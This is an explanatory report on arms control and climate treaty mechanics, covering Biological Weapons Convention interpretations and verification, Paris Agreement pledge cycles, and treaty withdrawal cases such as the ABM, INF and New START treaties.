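Review conferences have used consensus declarations to settle doubts about what Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans. In 1991 the parties specified that it covers agents that harm plants and animals as well as people. The Fourth BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) restates other understandings from earlier conferences, including that the ban covers artificially created or altered agents and applies to advances in fields such as genetic engineering. It also restates that releasing harmful germs in the open air without a peaceful justification is inconsistent with the ban.

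The parties' most important statement was about the use of biological weapons. Article I prohibits several activities but doesn't mention use. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of these weapons in war, but many countries had joined it on condition that they could retaliate in kind. At the 1996 conference, Iran proposed amending the convention to prohibit use explicitly. The parties instead declared that using biological agents for anything other than peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation" of Article I, since a state can't use a biological weapon without first making, acquiring or keeping one, all of which the article prohibits.

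A majority of the parties would have had to accept an amendment, and it would have bound only those that did. The others could have argued, until they accepted it, that the original text permitted use. The declaration avoided both problems because it recorded what all the parties already understood the treaty to mean.

An agreed interpretation gets its legal force from Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning and later practice that establishes such an agreement. The International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of legal experts, examined how this applies to conferences of the parties and gave the biological weapons declarations as an example.

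The commission concluded that an agreed reading does not have to be legally binding in itself. The duty still comes from the treaty, and the agreement helps establish what that duty is. A court would consider the agreement alongside the treaty's wording, context and purpose. The form of the agreement doesn't matter much. It can be a final declaration or a decision in the minutes of a meeting, if the parties clearly meant to interpret the treaty.

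All the parties must accept an interpretation for there to be an agreement under Article 31(3), although silence can sometimes count as acceptance. If 188 of the 189 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention supported an interpretation and one rejected it, the majority's view could at most be a supplementary aid to interpretation, which carries less weight. This gives arms control conferences a legal reason to prefer consensus, because outvoting a state does not show that it shares the majority's understanding of the treaty.

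Consensus alone doesn't make a decision an agreed interpretation of a treaty. The International Law Commission notes that governments often adopt decisions without intending to interpret the treaty. They may only be suggesting ways to carry it out or making political promises. Sometimes a government also limits what others can infer from its consent. When the parties to the Basel Convention agreed in 2011 on how to count ratifications of the waste export ban, Japan put on record that it accepted the method only in that instance.

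This distinction helps to explain why the results of NPT conferences have been less durable. In 2000 the parties agreed that the NPT's Article V, which promises to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, should be read in the light of the test ban treaty. This interpretation in practice ended any expectation of such explosions. Most of the thirteen steps, by contrast, were promises of future action. One was to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which is hard to read as a definition of anything in the NPT.

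Once the parties have agreed on a reading, one of them can't simply disown it later. In the commission's view, good faith protects the expectations that a shared interpretation creates. All the parties together can replace it, though, and conflicting practice can cast doubt on whether they ever agreed. They also can't use interpretation to add whatever they like to a treaty. For example, no reading of the Biological Weapons Convention would turn its general duty to consult and cooperate into a right to send inspectors.

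### Yearly information exchanges

The parties did use that duty to set up a voluntary reporting system. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", and in 1991 they expanded the system. Governments fill in forms about their research centres, vaccine factories, biological defence programmes and past weapons work, but face no penalty if they fail to report.

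Participation has been poor for most of the system's history. The 1996 conference acknowledged that not every party had taken part and that some reports were late or incomplete. The annual number of reports first reached 100 in 2023, 37 years after the parties created the system, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). Parties submitted 106 reports that year, 113 in 2024 (about 60 percent of today's 189 parties), and 101 in 2025 by mid-August.

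The reports are also hard to use. *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues) lists low participation, doubts about accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access to many reports among the system's limitations. Asking for more detail could make the reports more useful but discourage governments that already struggle with the forms, which the parties last updated in 2011. Because nobody checks the reports, even a complete set would not show whether a government was keeping its promises.

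### The verification protocol and its collapse

Governments began working on a stronger system in 1991, when the review conference set up a group of experts. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and evaluated 21 possible ways to check compliance. In 1994 the parties created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. States would have ratified the protocol separately, so the convention would not have needed amending.

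By spring 2001 the group's chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 210 pages. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, receive visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. A new organisation would have run the system.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said further redrafting would not help. It argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, but would expose American defence research and companies' secrets to foreign inspectors. Supporters thought declarations and visits would still make cheating riskier, even if they couldn't prove that a country was innocent. The American objection had some force, because a country can make biological weapons in small facilities and quickly remove the evidence. But the rejection left the parties with only the voluntary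 reports.

On the last day of the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The delegates suspended the meeting for a year and never revived the negotiations. CBW Events (2025) notes that the group could have carried on, as a number of delegates wanted, if it had not needed consensus.

Other governments could legally have completed a protocol among themselves, but it would have opened only their own laboratories to visits, not those of the United States or any other country that refused to join.

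### The working group created in 2022

In December 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention put verification back on the agenda after 21 years, when the ninth review conference created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's mandate covers seven topics and includes "possible legally binding measures", according to the text in UNIDIR (2026). The group decides by consensus.

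The group has concentrated on two new bodies, one to advise the parties on scientific developments and one to support cooperation between richer and poorer countries. Work on verification has moved more slowly. The draft discussed in August 2026 would create another working group on verification, and the facilitator reported disagreement over whether any future arrangements could be legally binding, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

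Procedure has taken up much of the time. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the parties couldn't agree on a programme of work or even rules of procedure (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025). They scheduled the next year's meetings and closed the meeting on the first day.

By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the working group's draft report. This overstates their progress because agreement on each paragraph was provisional until they accepted the whole report, and some of the hardest questions remained open. The parties disagreed about whether the new bodies should also have to decide by consensus, and about trade restrictions that some importing countries consider unfair. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States also held up several passages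 in August.

The group's last session is due on 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, thought agreement was possible but warned that without it "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) adds that many governments would be unwilling to commit another four years to a process that might produce nothing.

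The group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, wants a report that the 2027 review conference can put into effect immediately. Review conferences are held every five years, so if that one only starts another process, the parties may have to wait until 2032 to act on the results.

### Do failed conferences weaken a treaty?

After the NPT conference in May ended without a final document, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that the treaty's legal obligations remained in place. Inspections continue without such a document. The parties also failed to agree on one in 1980 and 1990, yet in 1995 they made the treaty permanent. Chatham House points out that far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty, in 2003, between the successful conference of 2000 and the failed one of 2005.

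Elbahtimy calls the idea that the NPT can manage without agreed outcomes "self-soothing", arguing that a treaty depends on its parties' political support as well as its text. Elbahtimy sees three failures in a row to agree an outcome as evidence of deep disagreement about what the NPT is for. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, similarly argues that governments still praise the treaty but do too little to carry it out.

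The record suggests that review conferences have become a poor way of strengthening the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it doesn't support a close link between a conference's outcome and the treaty's survival. By 2026 the parties had gone sixteen years without reaffirming or adding to their commitments at a review, according to UN Geneva's *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026). The nuclear-weapon states also largely failed to keep the promises made at the successful conferences of 2000 and 2010.

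Consensus at the 2026 review conference could even have hidden the problem. Article VI requires the parties to pursue "negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points out that the last draft called instead for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks. Adopting the draft would not have repealed Article VI, but the nuclear-weapon states could have cited the new wording as evidence that every party considered dialogue enough for now.

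The biological weapons conferences achieved more through interpretation, probably because their declarations required little of governments that were already obeying the treaty. Such governments did not have to change anything when they agreed that Article I covers artificial organisms. Inspections would have required them to spend money and give up secrecy, and the parties have not agreed on inspections in half a century.

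Chatham House contrasts the 2026 conference with the one in 1985, when the United States and the Soviet Union set aside their Cold War differences to reach consensus. The 1985 document also offers a way around a veto. On the test ban, it gave the majority's view "except for certain States" and then recorded those states' views. Viet could perhaps have handled the sentence on Iran the same way, if both sides had been willing. But a document that records conflicting views of what a treaty means can't serve as an agreed interpretation under Article 31(3).

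## The Paris Agreement's five-year cycle of stronger pledges

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, a government can strengthen its climate commitment without waiting for others to agree. Each party writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and replaces it every five years with one that is meant to go further. This cycle is often called the ratchet. The pledges sit in a public registry outside the treaty, so changing one requires no amendment or ratification. By contrast, the Doha Amendment put its targets in the text of the Kyoto Protocol and took eight years to enter into force.

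By 2023 the agreement had 195 parties, almost every country in the world. They aim to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement does not divide the necessary emissions cuts among them, so the result depends on what each government decides to offer.

### How the articles fit together

Article 4.9 requires each party to submit a pledge every five years. The governments in Paris also decided that pledges should arrive at least nine to twelve months before the relevant climate summit. This gives the secretariat of the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC) time to add them up, as its *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) explains.

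Under Article 4.3, each party's new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond its current one and reflect its "highest possible ambition", given its responsibilities, capabilities and circumstances. The agreement doesn't define progression. In 2020 Brazil repeated its promise to cut emissions by 43 percent from the 2005 level by 2030, but raised its estimate of 2005 emissions from 2.1 billion to 2.8 billion tonnes. The same percentage cut would then have let it emit 1.6 billion tonnes in 2030 instead of 1.2 billion. Brazil restored the 1.2-billion-tonne target in 2023. China has promised to cut emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035, without saying how high the peak would be.

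Article 4.11 lets a party adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". In 2017 American officials argued over whether a party could also lower its pledge. Susan Biniaz, a lawyer who had helped negotiate the agreement for the United States, said it encouraged stronger targets but did not legally prohibit weaker ones.

Governments have made little recent use of Article 4.11. In 2021 the parties asked one another to strengthen their targets for 2030. By September 2025 only 13 countries, which together produce less than 1 percent of global emissions, had updated those targets in the latest round, according to a *UNEP* article on that year's Emissions Gap Report (Tandon and Keating, 2025). None of the G20 economies had strengthened theirs.

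Article 14 adds a global stocktake, a review of the parties' collective progress every five years. The first ended in Dubai in December 2023, when the parties called for tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030 and transitioning away from fossil fuels. Because the review is collective, the parties can agree that the world is off course without naming the countries responsible. Each government then decides for itself how to respond in its next pledge.

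Of the first 64 parties to submit pledges after the Dubai stocktake, 88 percent told the UNFCCC that its results had informed their plans, and 80 percent explained how. But Tandon and Keating report that only a third of the plans submitted by the end of September 2025 supported the transition away from fossil fuels.

The cycle is also slow. The stocktake finished in 2023, the pledges that were supposed to reflect it were due in 2025, and most of them set targets for 2035. The next stocktake is due in 2028.

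### What the parties are bound to do

The negotiators made the procedure binding and left the size of the cuts to each government, partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. On the last day in Paris, American negotiators found that the final draft used "shall" for rich countries' economy-wide emission targets, and they got it changed to "should".

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, clarified the parties' duties in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, an opinion that the UN General Assembly had requested.

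| Step | Legal position after the court's opinion |
|---|---|
| Submitting a new pledge every five years | Binding |
| Making each pledge a progression that reflects the highest possible ambition | Binding, but the standard differs by country |
| Taking domestic measures aimed at meeting the pledge | Binding, as a duty to make a serious effort |
| Reaching the pledged figure | Not binding |
| Strengthening a pledge between rounds | Optional |

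The court treated submitting a pledge as an obligation of result, so a party that submits nothing breaks the agreement. It treated carrying out the pledge as an obligation of conduct, so a party that adopts measures reasonably capable of meeting its target has complied even if it misses the target.

The court was stricter about the content of pledges than many governments had expected. It held that each party must take care that its pledge can make an adequate contribution to the temperature goal, and that the pledges together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. It expects more from countries with high past emissions and greater means. Some governments had argued that the word "will" in Article 4.3 expressed a hope, which would have left each party free to promise as little as it liked.

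A duty that depends on the combined total is hard to apply to any one party. If the pledges together fall short, each government can argue that its own was adequate and that the others promised too little. The court gave no formula for dividing the shortfall.

Enforcement is weak too. The opinion is advisory, and China, the United States and Russia have not accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so other states can't normally sue them there without their consent. The Paris Agreement's compliance committee can open a case on its own initiative when a party fails to submit a pledge. It can offer advice or record the failure, but it can't impose penalties or judge what a pledge contains.

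### The three rounds compared

Governments made their first pledges in 2015 and 2016 and their second around the Glasgow summit of 2021. The third round was due in 2025. In 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) calculated the annual rate at which carbon dioxide emissions from energy would change if governments kept each set of pledges. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each rate for the eleven years from 2024 to 2035.

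| Pledges | Yearly change in energy emissions | What 100 units would become in 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| None (actual trend since 2010) | +1.1% | 113 |
| First round | +0.6% | 107 |
| Second round | about −1% | 90 |
| Third round | +0.4% | 104 |
| Third round, including conditional pledges | −0.3% | 97 |

Conditional pledges are ones a country will carry out only if it receives outside help, usually money. Even if countries meet all of them, the new round implies no faster cuts than the Glasgow round did. The pledges have therefore become stronger only once, between the first and second rounds.

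Some of the apparent loosening comes from a change in membership. The second round included an American promise to halve emissions from 2005 levels by 2030. The IEA left the United States out of the third round because the country had withdrawn from the agreement.

Countries also differ widely within this total. Advanced economies' new pledges imply that their energy emissions will fall by 5.5 percent a year, which would cut them by almost half in eleven years. Energy emissions from the poorer developing economies would still grow by 2.6 percent a year, slightly less than the 2.7 percent implied by their previous pledges. A few countries changed the kind of pledge they made. Nigeria, for example, had pledged cuts against a forecast of rising emissions, and now pledges to emit 32.2 percent less in 2035 than it did in 2018.

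### Late and missing pledges

The third round of pledges was due in February 2025 so that the UNFCCC could assess the world's combined pledges in a report for that November's summit, but 95 percent of countries missed the deadline. By the end of September only 64 parties had submitted a pledge. These covered about 30 percent of global emissions, so the UNFCCC could not draw conclusions about the world as a whole in its report.

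The UN Development Programme (UNDP) counted 128 parties with new pledges by the end of 2025. India and Argentina were the only G20 members without one. More than 50 parties due to announce pledges at the November summit had postponed them until 2026 for political and practical reasons.

These counts can jump because the EU submits one pledge for itself and its 27 member states. A year later, the UNFCCC's draft *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), from the November 2026 summit, commended 163 parties for submitting new pledges. That left 31 of the 194 parties still in the agreement without one, 21 months after the deadline.

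The second round of pledges, due in 2020, was also slow. According to the UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* (2023), 180 parties had submitted new or updated pledges by September 2023. The third round could still reach a similar number. Governments have treated the deadline as flexible, even though submitting a pledge is the most clearly binding part of the cycle.

### How far the pledges fall short

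In October 2026 UNEP compared the new pledges with the cuts needed to meet the Paris goals. The table shows its estimates, all relative to 2025 emissions. They come from the official summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries fully carry out their pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
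| Needed for the lowest-overshoot path to 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |

On the lowest-overshoot path, warming would probably peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. UNEP concluded that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C by a significant amount.

The shortfall against that path grows from at least 10 percentage points in 2030 to at least 30 in 2035. *The new NDCs for 2035*, a brief from PBL, the Dutch government's environmental research agency, also found a larger gap for 2035 than for 2030. Each pledge can go beyond the last while the parties as a group fall further behind.

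The UNFCCC's own figures look worse, but they are measured from 2019, when emissions were lower than in 2025. Its October 2026 synthesis found that the pledges would cut emissions by 6 percent by 2035, or 9 percent with conditional pledges, according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026).

A rough conversion removes most of the difference. In November 2025 the UNFCCC projected emissions of 48.9 billion tonnes in 2035, about 12 percent below 2019, as Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025) reported. This implies about 55.6 billion tonnes in 2019. UNEP puts the 2025 total at 58.4 billion. Cutting 6 percent from the 2019 level leaves 52.2 billion tonnes, which is 11 percent below 2025, and cutting 9 percent leaves 50.6 billion, which is 13 percent below. Both results fall within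 UNEP's range. (The two organisations don't count emissions from land in exactly the same way, so the match is only approximate.)

UNEP has also changed the path to 1.5°C against which it measures pledges. The earlier path assumed that deep cuts would begin in 2020, and measured against it, the pledges would leave a gap of 25 billion tonnes in 2035. The new path starts in 2025 and allows more warming along the way. The gap is now 16 billion tonnes, which is nine billion smaller only because the path changed.

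### The American withdrawals

Article 28 lets a party give notice of withdrawal after three years in the agreement, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. President Obama brought the United States into the agreement in 2016 without asking the Senate, so later presidents could leave and return without asking it either.

President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017 but could not give notice until November 2019. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election that Trump lost. President Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country was a party again by 19 February 2021. Rejoining started a new three-year wait before the country could give notice, but this had ended by February 2024, so Trump could give notice as soon as he returned to office. He ordered the second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and it took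 effect on 27 January 2026.

By then the United States had made two further pledges, in 2021 and 2024, and it abandoned both by withdrawing. UNEP's 2025 report estimated that all countries' pledges would cut emissions by 12 to 15 percent from 2019 levels by 2035, but by only 9 to 11 percent without the American pledge. The American pledge therefore accounted for about a quarter of the promised cuts. American emissions will probably still fall, though more slowly than UNEP had expected a year earlier.

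The effect on projected temperatures is smaller. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses governments' climate policies, estimates in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) that removing the American targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to warming by 2100. UNEP's estimate was about 0.1°C.

In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to leave the UN climate convention, under which the Paris Agreement was adopted. Only parties to the convention can join the agreement, so a future president who wanted to return to the agreement would have to rejoin both. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether it would have to vote again.

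### Whether the cycle or cheap technology lowered projected warming

According to UNEP, the policies in place when governments adopted the Paris Agreement would have led to just below 4°C of warming this century. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reported that in October 2026 UNEP projected 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries meet their pledges in full. UNEP's 2025 report called the agreement "pivotal" to the improvement. The draft from the 2026 summit also cites the fall in projected warming as a sign that the agreement is working.

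The cycle could plausibly have helped, because a government that must publish a target every five years has to assign officials to prepare it, and opponents and courts at home can then hold the government to that target. Of the 64 parties that submitted early in the latest round, 41 percent cited comprehensive climate laws that would help them carry out their pledges. But other things also changed after 2015, so the fall in projected warming does not show that the cycle helped.

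The main one was the price of clean energy. According to UNEP, solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Some pledges seem to have followed this growth rather than caused it. In 2020 China promised to have at least 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030, and it passed that in 2024. Russia and Turkey are on course to cut emissions by more than they have pledged, so their targets currently require nothing of them and are what Downs and his colleagues would call shallow commitments.

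However, technology and policy are hard to separate, because governments helped make solar panels cheap. *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) attributes about 60 percent of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that encouraged demand. Those policies came before the Paris Agreement, so this finding is better evidence for subsidies than for the ratchet.

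Some of the improvement in projected warming comes from changes in how the projections are made. UNEP's estimates of warming fell by 0.3°C between its 2024 and 2025 reports. UNEP attributed 0.2°C of this to new pledges and policy projections and the rest to changes in method, and expected the American withdrawal to reverse 0.1°C. A whole round of pledges therefore lowered the estimates by not much more than a change in modelling did. Climate Action Tracker found no effect from the third round, since its projection for the 2030 and 2035 targets stayed at 2.6°C. It describes climate action as having "essentially stalled" for five years.

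In December 2015 the same group projected warming of 3.6°C under existing policies and 2.7°C if governments kept their first pledges. It now projects 2.7°C under existing policies. It has changed its methods since then, but governments seem to have roughly caught up with their first pledges while adding little to them.

Researchers can measure what a policy achieves by comparing emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without it. A 2026 UNEP review of more than 220 such evaluations found that policies in the electricity sector cut emissions by an average of 9 percent, according to EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026). *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) examined about 1,500 policies in 41 countries and found 63 cases of large reductions. Studies like these can distinguish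 the effect of a carbon tax from that of falling solar prices, but they can't show whether a government would have introduced the tax without the Paris Agreement.

To answer that, researchers would need a group of similar countries outside the agreement, but almost every country joined within a few years. The American withdrawals don't provide a fair comparison either. The United States left under a president who also opposed climate policy at home, so his opposition could explain both the withdrawals and any weakening of American policy afterwards.

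Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a review, though only on a small scale. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, had groups of players pledge and then pay money to avoid a shared loss. In some groups, players also reviewed one another's pledges and payments. The review led players to set higher targets and make larger pledges, but had little effect on how much they paid. Unlike governments, though, the players had no voters or courts that could hold them to a pledge.

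## Withdrawal, expiry and suspension

The United States could leave the Paris Agreement twice because the agreement has a clause that lets parties withdraw after giving notice. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can't withdraw from a treaty that has no rules on exit unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the party must give twelve months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave a UN human rights treaty that had no exit clause. The UN rejected the attempt, and in 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report under the treaty (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*).

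A party may instead suspend a treaty, meaning it stops carrying out its obligations but remains a party. This is lawful if the treaty allows it, if all the parties agree, or in some cases if another party has seriously broken the treaty.

### How much notice a party must give

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied a random sample of 142 agreements. Helfer reports that 60 percent of them (about 86) had a withdrawal clause, including almost all the human rights agreements but fewer than half of the security agreements. The most common notice periods are twelve months and six months. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement and places that length at the 28th percentile of the 86, so roughly seven in ten set a longer period.

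A party must keep to the treaty during the notice period, and it remains responsible afterwards for earlier violations. It can also cancel its notice, which makes the period useful for bargaining. In November 1965 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which capped what airlines owed crash victims. After the airlines agreed to a much higher cap for flights to and from the country, the United States cancelled its notice a day before it would have left.

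A notice period also limits what a party can gain by leaving suddenly. Suppose a country leaves an arms treaty to build a banned weapon, and its rivals need eight months to prepare a response.

| Notice required | Time after exit when rivals are still unprepared | Time a party must wait if it has a good reason to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 6 months |
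| 12 months | None | 12 months |

Long notice protects the parties that stay, though less so if the departing country begins work in secret. It also delays a party that needs to respond to a country outside the treaty. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, cites Koremenos's finding that treaties tend to require longer notice where the parties have a strong incentive to cheat.

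### The "extraordinary events" clause

Most withdrawal clauses let a party leave without giving a reason, but arms control treaties usually require one. Under the standard wording, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized its supreme interests". It must then tell the other parties what those events are.

The United States wanted a withdrawal clause of this kind in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, partly because China might test a weapon without joining. China tested one in 1964, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

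The withdrawing party decides for itself whether the events are serious enough. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* argues that it must still decide in good faith. In practice this has been a weak restraint. In *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, Ahlström compares North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He found neither country's reasons persuasive and concluded that the duty to explain had not moderated either decision.

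### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States could have. Any party could end the treaty for all five members by giving two years' notice, but not before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934.

The parties had ways to revise the treaty. It provided for a conference after eight years to consider new technology, and a party could request another if its security changed. The main naval powers met in London in 1930 and 1935, but Japan wanted the same limit as Britain and the United States. They refused because they had to defend several oceans, while Japan could concentrate its fleet in the western Pacific. Japan walked out in January 1936. Equality might have kept Japan in, but a better revision procedure would not have made Britain and the United States accept it.

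The long notice did give the other parties time to prepare. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. Britain, France and the United States had also signed a replacement treaty that let them loosen its limits if an outsider built larger ships. In 1938, after Japan refused to disclose its plans, they raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. By then Japan was building ships of more than 60,000 tons.

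### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon suspected that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and they asked to visit two more sites. In March 1993 North Korea gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

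Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. On 10 January 2003 North Korea revived its earlier notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and said it would be out the next day. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Finke notes that many parties still don't recognise the withdrawal.

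Revising the treaty would not have solved this problem, because North Korea objected to inspections that would have revealed its violations, and the other parties could not have exempted it without defeating the treaty's purpose. The separate deal offered North Korea something the treaty did not, and probably helped delay its withdrawal by several years.

### The United States and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

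In December 2001, the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". Ahlström points out that the planned defences would have violated the treaty, so the United States left before breaking its rules, whereas North Korea broke the rules of the Non-Proliferation Treaty before leaving it.

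Better means of revision had the best chance of preventing a withdrawal in the case of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002. The United States and the Soviet Union had amended the treaty in 1974 to reduce the number of defence sites each could have from two to one. In 2000 the Clinton administration proposed an amendment that would have allowed 100 interceptors in Alaska, but Russia refused. Each side could veto changes, and the US Senate's hostility had already stopped the 1997 agreements on shorter-range defences. If Russia had accepted the Alaskan site, George W. Bush would have had a weaker case for leaving. But his administration wanted to develop missile defences without asking Russia's permission, and no amendment that kept meaningful limits would have allowed that.

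The day after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. START II had not entered into force, and Russia had made its ratification conditional on the survival of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Ahlström wrote soon after the American and North Korean withdrawals that neither country had suffered any negative consequences for leaving, which understates the consequences for the United States.

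### The end of the INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and said that American missile defence launchers in Europe could fire cruise missiles. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 but did not settle either complaint.

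The United States gave six months' notice of its withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 2 February 2019, and both the United States and Russia immediately suspended their obligations. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did, but it abandoned this promise in August 2025.

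American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build the missiles it banned. Russia had a similar complaint about its neighbours, and in 2007 the two governments jointly invited other countries to accept the same ban, but none did. China had a large force of these missiles and little reason to give them up. A simpler amendment procedure would not have brought China in or removed the missile that Russia denied having. A commission able to order inspections might have settled the dispute over that missile earlier, but the treaty provided for no inspections after 2001.

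### New START runs out

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It entered into force in February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it once, by up to five years. They agreed to do so two weeks after President Biden took office in January 2021.

On-site inspections under New START had stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty. According to The Republic, it said it couldn't admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. It promised to respect the treaty's limits. The treaty had no suspension clause, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Both sides then stopped exchanging data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) cites American reports that found no large-scale Russian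 activity above the limits, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that American officials wanted any new treaty to address China's growing arsenal and all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that New START did not limit. China refused to take part. Russia said on 11 February that it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

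The Federation of American Scientists estimated that both countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals by loading as many warheads as possible onto their existing missiles and bombers. It thought this very unlikely but considered smaller increases possible over the next few years. The United States could load bombers within days or weeks, but adding warheads across its submarine fleet would take many months.

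The treaty could end easily because it had a fixed term. The parties had already used their only extension, so another legally binding extension would have required an amendment, and probably a Senate vote. Russia offered an informal promise to keep the limits, which was easier, but the United States did not reply. A treaty that continued until a party gave notice would have stayed in force without a reply. But that might only have preserved the text, because Russia had already stopped the inspections and data exchanges.

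### Whether easy exit helps or harms a treaty

The case for easy exit is that a government will accept stricter limits if it knows it can leave when they prove harmful. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy. Such a clause can also give a government an alternative to cheating in secret. A departing party has to announce its decision, so the others know they need to respond. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) adds that long notice may attract members, because each knows the others can't leave suddenly.

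There is little direct evidence that exit clauses produce deeper commitments. Governments often include these clauses, which suggests that they value them. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book, reports that the average agreement has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause. Kucik and Reinhardt found that flexibility encourages countries to join and promise more, but they studied antidumping rules, not withdrawal. An exit clause also doesn't always reassure a government. The US Senate rejected the test ban treaty even though it had a withdrawal clause.

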